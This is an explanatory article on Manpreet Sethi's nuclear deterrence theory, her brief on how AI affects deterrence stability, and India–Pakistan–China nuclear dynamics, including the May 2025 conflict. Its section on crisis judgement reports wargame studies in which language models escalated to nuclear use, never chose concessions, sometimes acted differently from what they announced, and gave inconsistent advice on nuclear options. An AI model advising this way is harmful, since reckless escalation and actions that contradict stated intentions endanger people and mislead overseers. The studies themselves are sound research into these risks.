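# Manpreet Sethi on AI, nuclear command and control, and South Asian stability

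## Who is Manpreet Sethi, and what does she think keeps nuclear deterrence stable?

Manpreet Sethi is an Indian scholar of nuclear strategy. She is a Distinguished Fellow at the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (CAPSS) in New Delhi, where she leads the project on nuclear security, and Senior Research Adviser at the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), a Seoul-based organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. For more than 25 years she has written on nuclear energy, arms control, disarmament and, above all, nuclear deterrence, the practice of preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. She began writing about artificial intelligence later in her career. Her main text on it is a policy brief, *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* (2026), in which she analyses AI using a theory of deterrence she had long applied to India, Pakistan and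 China.

Sethi earned her doctorate at Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi in 1997. According to the biography in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Challenges to India's Security and its Nuclear Doctrine*, she then worked until 2002 at the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses, then the city's only national security think tank. She left to become a founding member of the Centre for Air Power Studies, where she helped design the nuclear research programme and has led it ever since. The centre, renamed CAPSS in July 2025, describes itself as autonomous, though the Vice Chief of the Air Staff and a senior finance official of the Defence Ministry sit on its board of trustees because of their posts. Sethi also runs a regular course there on nuclear strategy for senior military officers and for officials from the foreign ministry, the atomic energy department and the National Security Council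 Secretariat. More than 1,400 officers had taken it by the time of her Belfer Center seminar.

Sethi has published books on both nuclear deterrence and disarmament. In 2009 she wrote *Nuclear Strategy: India's March towards Credible Deterrence* and edited *Towards a Nuclear Weapons Free World*. APLN's *Manpreet SETHI* also lists *Code of Conduct for Outer Space: Strategy for India* (2015). Sethi and Rakhra (2025) collected essays by Indian women on disarmament in *Emerging from the Shadows*. Sethi wrote the closing chapter, on whether India can and should help the world disarm.

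She served on the Prime Minister's Informal Group on Disarmament in 2012 and received the K Subrahmanyam award for strategic studies in 2014. *Dr Manpreet Sethi*, a profile by BASIC, a think tank where she is a non-resident fellow, lists commendations from the Chief of the Air Staff (2020), the Commander-in-Chief of the Strategic Forces Command (2022) and the Chief of Defence Staff (2026). The Strategic Forces Command manages India's nuclear forces. Sethi is close to the institutions whose doctrine she defends, though she does not speak for the Indian government. That closeness is relevant when weighing her judgements of Indian restraint.

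### The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network and the Doomsday Clock

APLN brings together more than 180 people from across the region, most of them former political, diplomatic and military leaders, along with officials and scholars. It publishes research and policy recommendations, and its long-term aim is to eliminate nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. Sethi advises on its research and writes for it, and her brief on AI carries a notice that the views are hers alone.

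That brief opened a new line of work. On 23 January 2026 the network announced, in APLN's *New Research Vertical* (2026), a research programme on disruptive technologies and nuclear risks, with Sethi's paper as its first publication. By June the programme covered six subjects, according to APLN's *Are Disruptive Technologies Reshaping the Asia-Pacific?* (2026):

- military AI in command and control
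- hypersonic weapons and the shorter time they leave for decisions
- cyber weaknesses in nuclear infrastructure
- early-warning systems in space
- conventional precision missiles
- "fail-safe" measures against accidental or unauthorised launch

Sethi's brief is general and does not analyze India or Pakistan, but other contributors wrote about particular countries. Sahar Khan wrote on AI in the Indian and Pakistani militaries, Jingdong Yuan on AI in China's, and Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat on AI in nuclear systems, including India's. APLN's *Disruptive Technologies and Nuclear Risks* reports that the network's members, when polled, named cyberattacks on nuclear command systems as the greatest emerging threat. The poll is evidence of what experienced people worry about, not of how likely such an attack is.

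Sethi also hosts APLN's video series *Talking Nuclear*, in which she interviews veteran diplomats about the present state of nuclear affairs, past arms control successes and ways forward. Her first guest was Sujata Mehta, India's former representative to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Mehta found the lack of guardrails and expert oversight for technologies such as AI particularly disturbing.

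Sethi has also served on two international bodies. She has been a member of the International Group of Eminent Persons, which Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, set up to look for paths to a world without nuclear weapons. In July 2024 she joined the Science and Security Board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Starkey, 2024). Each year the board sets the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic clock on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. On 27 January 2026 the board set it at 85 seconds to midnight, closer than ever before (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026). The setting reflects the board's judgement and can't be converted into a probability of war.

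AI was one of several reasons. The board noted that the United States, Russia and China are building AI into their defence sectors despite the dangers, and that AI could worsen the spread of disinformation. It urged the three governments to discuss guidelines for military AI, "particularly in nuclear command and control systems". In a companion text, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), the board cites the head of US Strategic Command, who had recently said that a human will always make the final decision on nuclear use but that AI might conceivably enter the decision-support systems, which gather and interpret information for the people who decide. The board worries that heavy dependence on software whose workings nobody can inspect could be a serious danger even if a human makes the choice. Sethi reaches a similar conclusion in her own brief, but the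 board's texts give its members' collective view and don't identify her contribution.

### What makes deterrence stable

Sethi's theory begins with mutual vulnerability, in which two nuclear-armed states can each do the other unacceptable harm and neither can prevent it. Each therefore has a reason to hold back. But a state whose weapons would all be destroyed in a surprise attack cannot deter an enemy prepared to launch one. It needs a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Strategists call an attack a "splendid first strike" if it destroys the enemy's nuclear forces or command so completely that no retaliation follows.

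To see how demanding that is, suppose a state owns 100 warheads and an attacker destroys 95 of them. By ordinary military standards the strike is a remarkable success, but the attacker may still lose five cities. Sethi (2014), in *Counter-Strike*, an article on India's nuclear strategy, called a fully disarming or decapitating strike against nuclear states' existing arsenals "well-nigh impossible". Her argument also depends on a premise she states openly, that no rational government would regard any nuclear damage as acceptable. This leaves her argument open to objection, because in the same article she quotes Robert McNamara, a former US defence secretary, as saying that leaders in a severe crisis are likely to be neither well informed nor coolly rational. Mutual vulnerability is a strong barrier against deliberate attack by a government that understands the likely losses, but it offers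 much less protection against a government acting on a mistake.

This is why Sethi considers the pressures on the people who control nuclear arsenals as well as the size of those arsenals. In *Complexities of Achieving Strategic Stability in Southern Asia* (2020), she traces the idea of strategic stability to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, after which Washington and Moscow looked for ways to live with each other's weapons. She divides it into crisis stability, in which neither side in a crisis gains by using nuclear weapons first, and arms race stability, in which neither side feels driven to answer the other's weapons with more or better ones.

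Crisis stability can fail even when no splendid first strike is possible. If state B merely believes that state A could destroy its missiles on the ground, B has a reason to fire them early ("use them or lose them") or to adopt launch on warning, a posture that allows retaliation after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. State A, aware of B's temptation, then has a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer peace. The remedy is survivability, which means having weapons that an enemy cannot find or destroy all at once. A state that trusts its forces to survive can wait before firing. The means Sethi lists include hardened storage sites, deception, mobile launchers, spreading weapons over different delivery systems and some defence of the weapons themselves.

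Arms race stability requires governments to leave their own populations exposed, which they find harder. If A builds missile defences that might stop a weakened retaliatory strike, B will want more missiles to get through them. Sethi therefore treats rejecting missile defences as part of the bargain.

Surviving missiles are useless if nobody can order their launch. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures, sensors and links through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends or withholds the order. It must provide both positive control, which ensures that the weapons work when the rightful authority orders their use, and negative control, which ensures that they stay unused at all other times. Sethi gives encryption as an example of negative control, since it keeps launch codes from anyone without authority. Strengthening one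 kind of control tends to weaken the other. For example, letting field commanders launch on their own makes retaliation more certain if the capital is destroyed, but it also increases the number of people who might launch by mistake or without permission.

Sethi favours credible minimum deterrence, an arsenal just large and secure enough to promise unacceptable retaliation. She reasons that nuclear weapons are better suited to deterrence by punishment, which threatens to inflict pain after an attack, than to deterrence by denial, which aims to defeat the attack itself. Punishment takes few weapons, particularly in a region as densely populated as South Asia. The minimum depends on how many warheads would survive an attack, so if an enemy gets better at finding them, a state must own more or work harder to hide them.

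### India's nuclear doctrine

India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In August 1999 an advisory board under the strategist K Subrahmanyam, after whom Sethi's award is named, presented a draft doctrine. The government published its own version on 4 January 2003, in a short release from the Prime Minister's Office (2003). It has eight points:

1. India will build and maintain a credible minimum deterrent.
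2. It adopts a posture of "No First Use": it will use nuclear weapons only to retaliate against a nuclear attack on Indian territory or on Indian forces anywhere.
3. If an enemy strikes first, India will answer with a nuclear attack that is "massive and designed to inflict unacceptable damage".
4. Only the civilian political leadership can authorise retaliation, through the Nuclear Command Authority.
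5. India will not use nuclear weapons against states that do not have them.
6. If India, or Indian forces anywhere, suffer a major attack with biological or chemical weapons, India keeps "the option of retaliating with nuclear weapons".
7. It will continue strict export controls on nuclear and missile materials and technologies, take part in negotiations on a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons, and observe its moratorium on nuclear tests.
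8. It remains committed to a world free of nuclear weapons, through "global, verifiable and non-discriminatory nuclear disarmament".

The sixth point is the written exception to no first use, since it allows India to use nuclear weapons first in a war. It comes immediately after the promise to non-nuclear states and opens with "However", so it appears to qualify that promise too. The second point contains no exception, but it covers a wide range of nuclear attacks. A single small nuclear weapon used against Indian troops on Pakistani soil would count as an attack on "Indian forces anywhere" and, under the third point, would call for massive retaliation.

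The release also describes the Nuclear Command Authority, which consists of a Political Council and an Executive Council. The Political Council, chaired by the Prime Minister, is the only body that can authorise nuclear use. The Executive Council, under the National Security Advisor, advises it and carries out its decisions. The cabinet's security committee also approved alternate chains of command for retaliatory strikes. In NC3 terms, the Political Council's sole authority serves negative control, and the alternate chains serve positive control by allowing retaliation even if an attack kills the leadership.

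### A secure arsenal and a world without one

Sethi has defended this doctrine for years, including its pledge of no first use. When Indian commentators called for a revision after terrorist attacks and border incidents, she replied in *Counter-Strike* that the principles were sound and that India should work on its capability, political resolve and signalling. She separates doctrine, the principles that say what the weapons are for, from strategy, the plan for achieving this, and posture, the visible state of the forces. India's weapons are meant to deter, and to retaliate if deterrence fails. Its strategy is therefore to have enough warheads, a range of delivery systems that includes submarines, and a command system that survives. She thinks India does not need the large numbers of accurate multiple-warhead missiles, the superiority over the enemy or the launch authority delegated down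 the ranks that fighting and winning a nuclear war would require.

The same reasoning underlies her support for both an Indian deterrent and disarmament. If nuclear weapons can only deter, and can do so in small numbers, most of what the larger powers build adds expense and danger but not safety. In a commentary excerpted in APLN's *Revisit Role of Nuclear Weapons To Make the Right Choices*, she calls the usefulness that governments see in these weapons "chimerical" and notes that no nuclear state has found it worthwhile to use them in 75 years. She sees few situations in which deliberate use could even appear useful, but thinks large arsenals on hair-trigger alert make accidental use more likely.

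This is a good argument for keeping nuclear arsenals small, but not by itself for abolishing them. If secure second-strike forces keep the peace between rivals, each rival has a reason to keep them. India's official answer, in its eighth point, is that disarmament must be global, verifiable and non-discriminatory, so India need not disarm first. On those terms, a state can maintain its deterrent and call for abolition without contradiction, though it can also do both indefinitely. The risk of accident is a stronger link between Sethi's two commitments, because survivable forces and relaxed alert levels reduce that risk but only abolition would end it.

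## How does Sethi think AI could unsettle nuclear deterrence?

Sethi's January 2026 brief applies her theory of stability to AI, starting with the systems that surround the launch decision. Governments widely accept that a human should make that decision, and Sethi agrees. But she points out that armed forces already use AI to gather intelligence, process data and identify targets, and that the results reach the person who decides. If software sorts ten thousand satellite images and passes twelve to an analyst, nobody looks at the rest. A leader could keep full authority over the weapons and still base the decision on information that a machine selected and interpreted.

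Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes evidence for this from the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who gave people a monitoring task. Those with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than those with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its bad advice even when it contradicted their training and other, fully valid indicators. Researchers call this automation bias. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, imagines the extreme case, in which AI handles everything from the satellite data to a confident recommendation, and the leader who makes the decision has no other information.

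It is harder to establish how far this has gone. Sethi writes that AI is increasingly part of nuclear architectures, while Lin notes that the public doesn't know how any particular country uses it in nuclear command. Scharre and Depp write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that in the United States, AI for nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. This is roughly the pattern Sethi worries about, since intelligence and planning shape what leaders see in a crisis.

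She then describes four pathways to instability. In each, a technical change creates a fear that pushes a government towards a riskier posture.

### Retaliatory forces become easier to find

States protect their second-strike capability largely by moving it around on land-based launchers and submarines. AI can quickly combine data from many sensors, pick out patterns and match targets to weapons. Sethi expects this to make mobile missiles more visible and perhaps to expose submarines in the deep ocean. A government that fears for its missiles may then keep them on high alert in peacetime.

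*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also lists the detection of warheads, missiles and submarines among the ways AI could undermine deterrence. Horowitz describes how such detection might work, with drones following launchers for long periods and seabed sensors monitoring narrow passages such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom.

But he also explains that finding a launcher isn't enough. An attacker would have to track all the launchers at once across a large country and send their positions to its weapons, and the launchers would have moved by the time the weapons arrived. At sea, underwater drones are small, have little power and struggle to communicate. Watching even a few passages would take so many sensors that the attacker would need better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI. These are good reasons to doubt that AI alone will expose a retaliatory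 force soon. Horowitz adds that the danger grows if AI and the related technologies advance faster than most experts assume.

Sethi says this fear could also lead states to build countermeasures. Her example is Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone designed to slip past defences, though Horowitz reports controversy over whether it exists and how close it is to deployment. Her argument needs to distinguish new weapons like this from measures that help forces survive, such as the deception and mobility she lists herself, but she doesn't do so. A decoy that fools an enemy's image-recognition software lets its owner wait before firing, so it does more for crisis stability than a new weapon that frightens the other side.

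### Broken codes and forged threats

The second pathway involves NC3. Sethi warns that "AI advances in quantum computing" could break the encryption that protects launch codes and orders. An intruder could then read messages or send false ones, and even the suspicion of this could raise the risk of escalation. She doesn't say what posture a state would then adopt, but her account of positive and negative control suggests that it might let field commanders launch on their own.

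The brief conflates AI with quantum computing here. Quantum computers exploit the behaviour of matter at very small scales, and the best-known method for breaking codes with them, which Peter Shor published in 1994, does not use machine learning. On a large enough quantum computer, it would defeat the public-key systems that let two parties agree on a secret over an open line. Ciphers whose users already share a secret key would be weakened much less, and the US standards agency NIST published replacements for the vulnerable systems in 2024. AI may help engineers build quantum computers, but progress in AI does not show how close the codebreaking threat is.

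Cyber operations and deepfakes are more clearly AI risks. Sethi fears that hackers will use AI to steal information about nuclear forces, and that someone will release a fabricated video of a leader making a nuclear threat. She cites no case in which a deepfake has influenced a nuclear-armed government. Leaders with satellites and a working hotline can check such a video against other evidence, but the public cannot, so the video is more likely to create popular pressure to respond than to fool the leaders. Checking takes time, so a forgery would do the most harm in a crisis that was already moving fast.

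### Less time to decide

Military planners break an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. AI can shorten each of them. Sethi accepts that faster analysis could give leaders more time to think, but she expects it to speed up the fighting as well. Leaders would then escalate before they had considered the alternatives, and diplomats would have less time to find a way out. She contrasts this with the Cuban missile crisis, in which President Kennedy chose a naval blockade because it gave both sides time.

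Others argue that the same speed could strengthen deterrence. If AI recognises a launch sooner, Horowitz argues, the leader gains minutes to deliberate and feels less pressure to answer a false alarm. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study of American NC3 for the Federation of American Scientists, adds that AI could help to tell real missiles from space debris or reflected sunlight. It could also reroute messages around jamming and simulate how an adversary might react to a move. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) notes that better warning would reduce missed attacks as well as false alarms, making a surprise attack less attractive.

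It is uncertain whether AI would make warning more accurate, because there are no records of real nuclear attacks to train it on and developers would have to use simulated ones. Lin recalls that in November 1979 a training tape ended up in an operational American warning computer and produced a false alarm, which someone could identify only by looking beyond the sensor data. He argues that an AI system that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified it as a real attack, because a realistic training tape contains exactly the data that a real attack would produce.

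Sethi responds to the argument that AI gives leaders more time by arguing that both sides get faster. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI cuts six minutes from one country's assessment of a warning. Its leader gains six minutes to think if the attack takes as long as before. But if the rival has also cut ten minutes from its own preparations, the leader has four minutes less than before. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI can overwhelm decision-makers with information, in which case they spend the saved minutes reading. Hays sees real benefits in AI but still puts resilience ahead of speed in his recommendations.

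So how much AI's effect on decision time matters depends on how governments plan to use that time. A state that plans to launch on warning needs every minute, but one with secure retaliatory forces can wait, so AI's help with warning is closer to a pure gain for it.

### Can AI judge a crisis?

Sethi objects to AI in a crisis for more than its speed. She calls deterrence "a mind game" and argues that AI lacks the experience, intuition, grasp of context and creativity that de-escalation requires.

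The claim about creativity has not held up well. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected machines to need about 45 years to do mathematical research by themselves, but it took only nine. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. By July the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) thought brute force was highly unlikely to have found it.

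That doesn't show whether AI judges crises well. Unlike a proof, which mathematicians can check line by line, a prediction that a blockade will calm a rival can't be checked in advance. Lin makes the same distinction when he argues that AI is better suited to tasks with a clear right answer than to judging an adversary's intent.

Two experiments from 2026 give some evidence about crises. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to imitate accidents.

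Models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. They reached all-out nuclear war three times, though in two of those an accident had raised GPT-5.2's choice to that level. No model ever chose any of the eight forms of concession available. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

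In one game Gemini's notes included the possibility that GPT-5.2's record of empty threats might hide a real strike, but it still forecast only a threat, and GPT-5.2 struck. This example fits Sethi's worry about judgement better than her claim that machines cannot grasp context. Still, Payne describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial, with winners and losers, and no humans played them for comparison. His deadlines set the turn on which a losing side's defeat became final, but they did not shorten the time for thinking, which is the pressure Sethi has in mind.

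Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, ran a larger and simpler test. They gave eight models 151 scenarios as multiple-choice questions, about half of them on escalation. They varied the country and the wording and asked each version five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but the models chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers. The combined rate of threats and use was 31% when models advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States, with India among the three lowest.

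The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who consulted such a system once could not tell that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

Part of the gap between 95% and 2% comes from how nuclear use is counted. Payne counts games in which it happened at least once, and an average game had about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of such games would include it. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the choice of models, an opponent who retaliates and a game that must have a winner. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, but they cite a wargame between the United States and China, without nuclear options, in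 which Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

The two studies are a good reason not to rely on language models of this kind for crisis advice. They can't show that AI will always lack judgement, because their results apply only to particular models, and developers have since released newer ones.

### Believing that someone can win

Sethi's fourth pathway depends on what governments believe about AI, even if the technology doesn't work. A government that believes its rival's AI gives that rival an edge in both attack and defence may plan to strike first, before it loses its own deterrent. A state that has fallen behind may threaten to use nuclear weapons early in a conventional war. A government that overrates its own AI may also use it too confidently. Sethi quotes Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn's 2018 RAND Corporation report, *How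 Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, which warns that AI may be destabilising because it "works just well enough to feed uncertainty".

Horowitz expects this to be worst early on, when people think a technology works better than it does. Later, after disappointments, they may trust it too little and ignore a system that could have caught a false alarm. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype in the field. She points to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang's idea that a rival getting close to superintelligence could open a window for a disarming preventive strike. If she is right, the prediction is poor, but it could still do harm if a government believed it.

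### No attacker can be sure

Despite these four pathways, Sethi argues that an attacker can never be certain a first strike will disarm its enemy, however good AI becomes. The foundation of deterrence holds as long as the attacker cannot rule out retaliation, and a state that bets on a disarming first strike may be making a huge miscalculation.

A simple calculation, which is not Sethi's, shows how much certainty an attacker would need. Suppose a country has 50 launchers, and the attacker finds and destroys each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is *p*⁵⁰.

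| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance that none of the 50 survives | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 95% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 0.05 |

At 95% per launcher, the attacker still faces retaliation more than nine times out of ten, which supports Sethi's counterpoint. But the table also shows that the odds change quickly at the highest percentages. Going from 95% to 99% looks like a small technical improvement, yet it makes the attack more likely to succeed than fail.

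The launchers' chances of survival may not be independent, because one tracking network might guide the whole attack. In the extreme case, the network works perfectly 95% of the time and fails completely the other 5%. Each launcher still has a 95% chance of being destroyed, but the chance that none survives is also 95%, rather than the 8% it would be if their chances were independent. When the network fails, the attacker faces all 50 launchers. The defender has common weaknesses too, because a cyberattack that cuts the link between the capital and the launchers could leave all of them without orders, without destroying any. AI may therefore matter more by creating a single point of failure than by improving the odds against each launcher. Keeping different kinds of weapons on separate communication links would help defend against this.

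The arithmetic also helps explain why Sethi can consider deterrence robust and still worry about fear. An 8% chance of a clean first strike should deter any sane attacker, but the defender may find an 8% chance of losing its entire deterrent at once intolerable. The defender also doesn't know the true figure. If the real probability per launcher is 90% but the defender believes it is 99%, it will prepare for a 61% risk when the actual risk is half a percent. It may then adopt launch on warning, and a false alarm could start a war that the rival never intended. Sethi's counterweight does little to prevent this kind of accident, which is the main danger in most of her pathways.

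AI might also help stabilize deterrence by making the defender more confident. Horowitz suggests that uncrewed submarines able to stay at sea for months could make a small nuclear force harder to destroy, although having nobody on board raises the risk of accidents. Hays expects AI to help a country work out which of its forces have survived an attack. More broadly, Horowitz concludes that the more confidence states have in their second-strike capabilities, the less likely they are to use AI in ways that speed up escalation. This agrees with Sethi's theory and suggests that the states with the least secure arsenals will be the most tempted to automate.

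## What do AI and other new weapons change among India, Pakistan and China?

Sethi usually writes about "Southern Asia", meaning India, Pakistan and China. She thinks the rivalry between India and Pakistan is hard to understand without considering China. *Understanding the Nuclear Landscape in Southern Asia* (Sethi 2022) describes two hostile pairs, India–Pakistan and India–China. Pakistan and China are partners who cooperate on nuclear and missile technology. China measures its forces against those of the United States, so the region is part of a chain of four states.

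In this chain, each country's weapons and defences put pressure on the next. American missile defences have pushed China towards hypersonic weapons and missiles that carry several warheads, each able to hit a different target (MIRVs). China is also building its own defences, and Sethi argued in 2022 that Indian missiles would need multiple and manoeuvring warheads to get past them. India had tested a MIRV by 2024. Pakistan tested one in 2017, citing the spread of missile defences in the region. An Indian MIRV meant for China also looks threatening to Pakistan, because one missile could destroy several Pakistani launchers. Sethi lists MIRVs among the things a state needs for a first strike.

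In 2021 the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, proposed arms control and confidence-building between India and Pakistan. Drawing on the chain, Sethi replied in *Nuclear Deterrence And Stability In South Asia* that many of the proposals were unworkable because they left China out. The Pakistani scholar Rabia Akhtar (2022) would instead start with a bilateral dialogue on stability. Sethi's objection is strong against limits on warheads, since India also needs warheads to deter China, but much weaker against a better hotline to Islamabad, which would not hurt India in its dealings with Beijing.

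### Three ways of deterring

All three states began with credible minimum deterrence. Sethi (2024), in *Southern Asia 26 Years After the Nuclear Tests Review*, thinks only India has kept to it.

| State | Estimated warheads | What it wants to deter | How it does so |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | About 170 (2024) | Nuclear attack and blackmail | Assured retaliation by forces that can survive an attack |
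| Pakistan | About 170 (2024) | Nuclear attack and India's stronger conventional forces | The threat of first use, including short-range battlefield weapons |
| China | About 620 (January 2026) | Nuclear attack and coercion, above all by the United States | A growing arsenal, with nuclear and conventional missiles at the same bases |

Pakistan calls its approach full-spectrum deterrence. Its missiles range from battlefield weapons to ones that can fly 2,750 km, far enough to reach all of India. Pakistan says it threatens first use because India's conventional forces are superior. Sethi argues that the threat shields the terrorist groups Pakistan supports from Indian retaliation. She also sees a contradiction between Pakistan's claim that it delegates no launch authority and its battlefield weapons, which she thinks are effective only if it does.

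Sethi describes China's mixing of conventional and nuclear missiles as a deliberate gamble. An American strike on the conventional missiles might hit nuclear ones at the same base, and China hopes this danger will deter the United States from striking at all.

Ashok Kantha cites the Chinese figure, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in Business Standard's *What China's nuclear turn means for India* (2026). The arsenal grew by only about 20 warheads in the year to January 2026, compared with 100 the year before, but Kantha warns against taking comfort from this. China is building reactors that can make weapons-grade plutonium and has dug about 320 new missile silos. The Pentagon believes that more than 100 of them hold missiles, though satellite analysts have not confirmed it. Under Sethi's theory, these numbers are less worrying than the shift Kantha sees in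 China's posture, from assured retaliation towards "early-warning counterstrike", which resembles launch on warning.

Sethi concluded in 2024 that deliberate nuclear war had become less likely, because India, Pakistan and China can all now retaliate after an attack. She also concluded that inadvertent escalation had become more likely, which she blames on risky strategies, the lack of dialogue and new technology. The risky strategies she lists include Pakistan's battlefield nuclear weapons, China's mixing of nuclear and conventional forces at its bases, and India's "greater appetite for taking military action". Her criticism of India makes her analysis more credible, because she is close to the Indian armed forces.

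She also considers the India–Pakistan pair less stable than the India–China pair. In *Understanding Pathways to Nuclear Escalation in Southern Asia* (2024), a collection she edited, she explains that Indian and Chinese soldiers clash on nearly empty mountains, whereas terrorist attacks hit the Indian public directly and create pressure to respond.

### What each technology does

In *Emerging Technologies and Southern Asian Nuclear Deterrence*, Akhtar and Sethi (2024) consider why new technologies are triggering an arms race among the region's nuclear pairs. Akhtar, who is Pakistani, and Sethi, who is Indian, agree that the race exists, though many writers on each side blame the other for it.

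Precision weapons make a limited strike easier to control. In 2019 India bombed what it called a terrorist camp at Balakot in Pakistan, and Sethi credits precise weapons with helping to limit the damage. But she expects better weapons to make leaders more willing to use force. If a precise strike is half as likely to escalate as a crude one, but having precise weapons leads governments to strike three times as often, the total risk of escalation rises by half.

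Precise strikes could also threaten nuclear forces by accident. In the same collection, Tanvi Kulkarni imagines an Indian air strike that hits a Pakistani mobile launcher carrying a nuclear warhead. The warhead explodes, and Pakistan mistakes the explosion for a deliberate nuclear attack. She rates the scenario highly plausible, though she calls her ratings speculative. Even without an explosion, the loss of a nuclear launcher could make Pakistan fear for the rest.

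Dual-use missiles, which can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, create a similar uncertainty, because a defender can't tell which warhead is coming. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead, and Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. Pakistan's restraint is reassuring about how a country would respond to a single missile in peacetime, but less so about one that arrives during a battle.

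Sethi worries that hypersonic missiles will shorten response times, but between India and Pakistan these are already short. Ignoring air resistance and the Earth's curvature, a ballistic missile launched at 45 degrees covers a distance *R* in √(2*R*/*g*) seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For the roughly 700 km between Islamabad and New Delhi, that is just over six minutes. A hypersonic missile cruising at five times the speed of sound would take nearly eight. Faster ones would arrive sooner, but the larger change is that hypersonic missiles can manoeuvre, so, as Sethi notes, the defender may not know the target until the last moments.

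Space and cyber weapons threaten the systems that nuclear forces depend on. India and China have both tested weapons that destroy satellites, and they use satellites for reconnaissance and communication. Sethi fears that losing satellites or command networks in a crisis could create pressure to "use them or lose them" with nuclear weapons. It is also hard to work out who is responsible for cyber operations. Experts interviewed by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, say that the region discloses little publicly about cyberattacks and that non-state groups take part in them.

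### Missile defence for weapons or for cities

After the fighting of May 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced the Sudarshan Chakra, a layered system to protect India from enemy strikes. Sethi (2026) argues against trying to cover the whole country. India would need a vast network of sensors and interceptors, and separate defences against cruise missiles. Its rivals would respond with decoys and more warheads, and some warheads would still get through. She favours protecting only the assets most important for nuclear deterrence.

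Simple arithmetic supports her. Suppose a defence has an 80% chance of stopping each incoming warhead, independently of the others. If ten warheads are heading for ten cities, the chance of stopping them all is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If they are heading for ten launchers, the same defence saves eight on average, which leaves plenty for retaliation. Defending launchers also leaves the population exposed, so it preserves the mutual vulnerability her theory requires.

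The distinction is harder to maintain in practice because India's political leaders are in New Delhi, and a defence that protects them also protects millions of other people. Pakistan would have to trust India not to extend the defence, and would probably build more missiles in case India did.

### The 88-hour conflict of May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them Hindu tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and on 7 May struck what it described as terrorist infrastructure there. In her chapter of *Nuclear Wrap-Up 2025* (2025), Sethi writes that Pakistan then attacked Indian military and civilian targets, and that India responded by firing cruise missiles at Pakistani military targets. The fighting ended after 88 hours.

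Sethi identifies several new features: India and Pakistan used drones and missiles against each other for the first time, China gave the Pakistani military operational help, and disinformation spread widely through the media. She argues that precise weapons let India respond while keeping the risk of escalation low. She accuses Pakistan of playing up the nuclear danger to deter India.

Pakistan's government denied any part in the Pahalgam attack and offered to cooperate with a neutral investigation. It said India's strikes had killed civilians and its own attacks were self-defence. It also said it had shot down several Indian fighter jets, and India's Chief of Defence Staff later acknowledged losing some. On 10 May the Pakistani military announced a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then denied that one was planned. Sethi would call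 this brinkmanship, but it could also have been confusion within the government. Either way, India had to interpret it during a battle.

The two accounts support different lessons about precision. Sethi thinks India's weapons helped keep the conflict limited. But each side had struck the other's military bases within four days, and we can't tell from the conflict's quick end how close it came to continuing.

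Sethi says that the military hotlines between India and Pakistan were "not used optimally". A call between the two countries' directors general of military operations settled the ceasefire on 10 May, so the channel worked once both sides wanted to stop. They used it less to limit the fighting before then. India and Pakistan also exchange lists of nuclear facilities every year and warn each other of ballistic missile tests. But the missile agreement doesn't cover cruise missiles or drones, which set this conflict apart from earlier ones.

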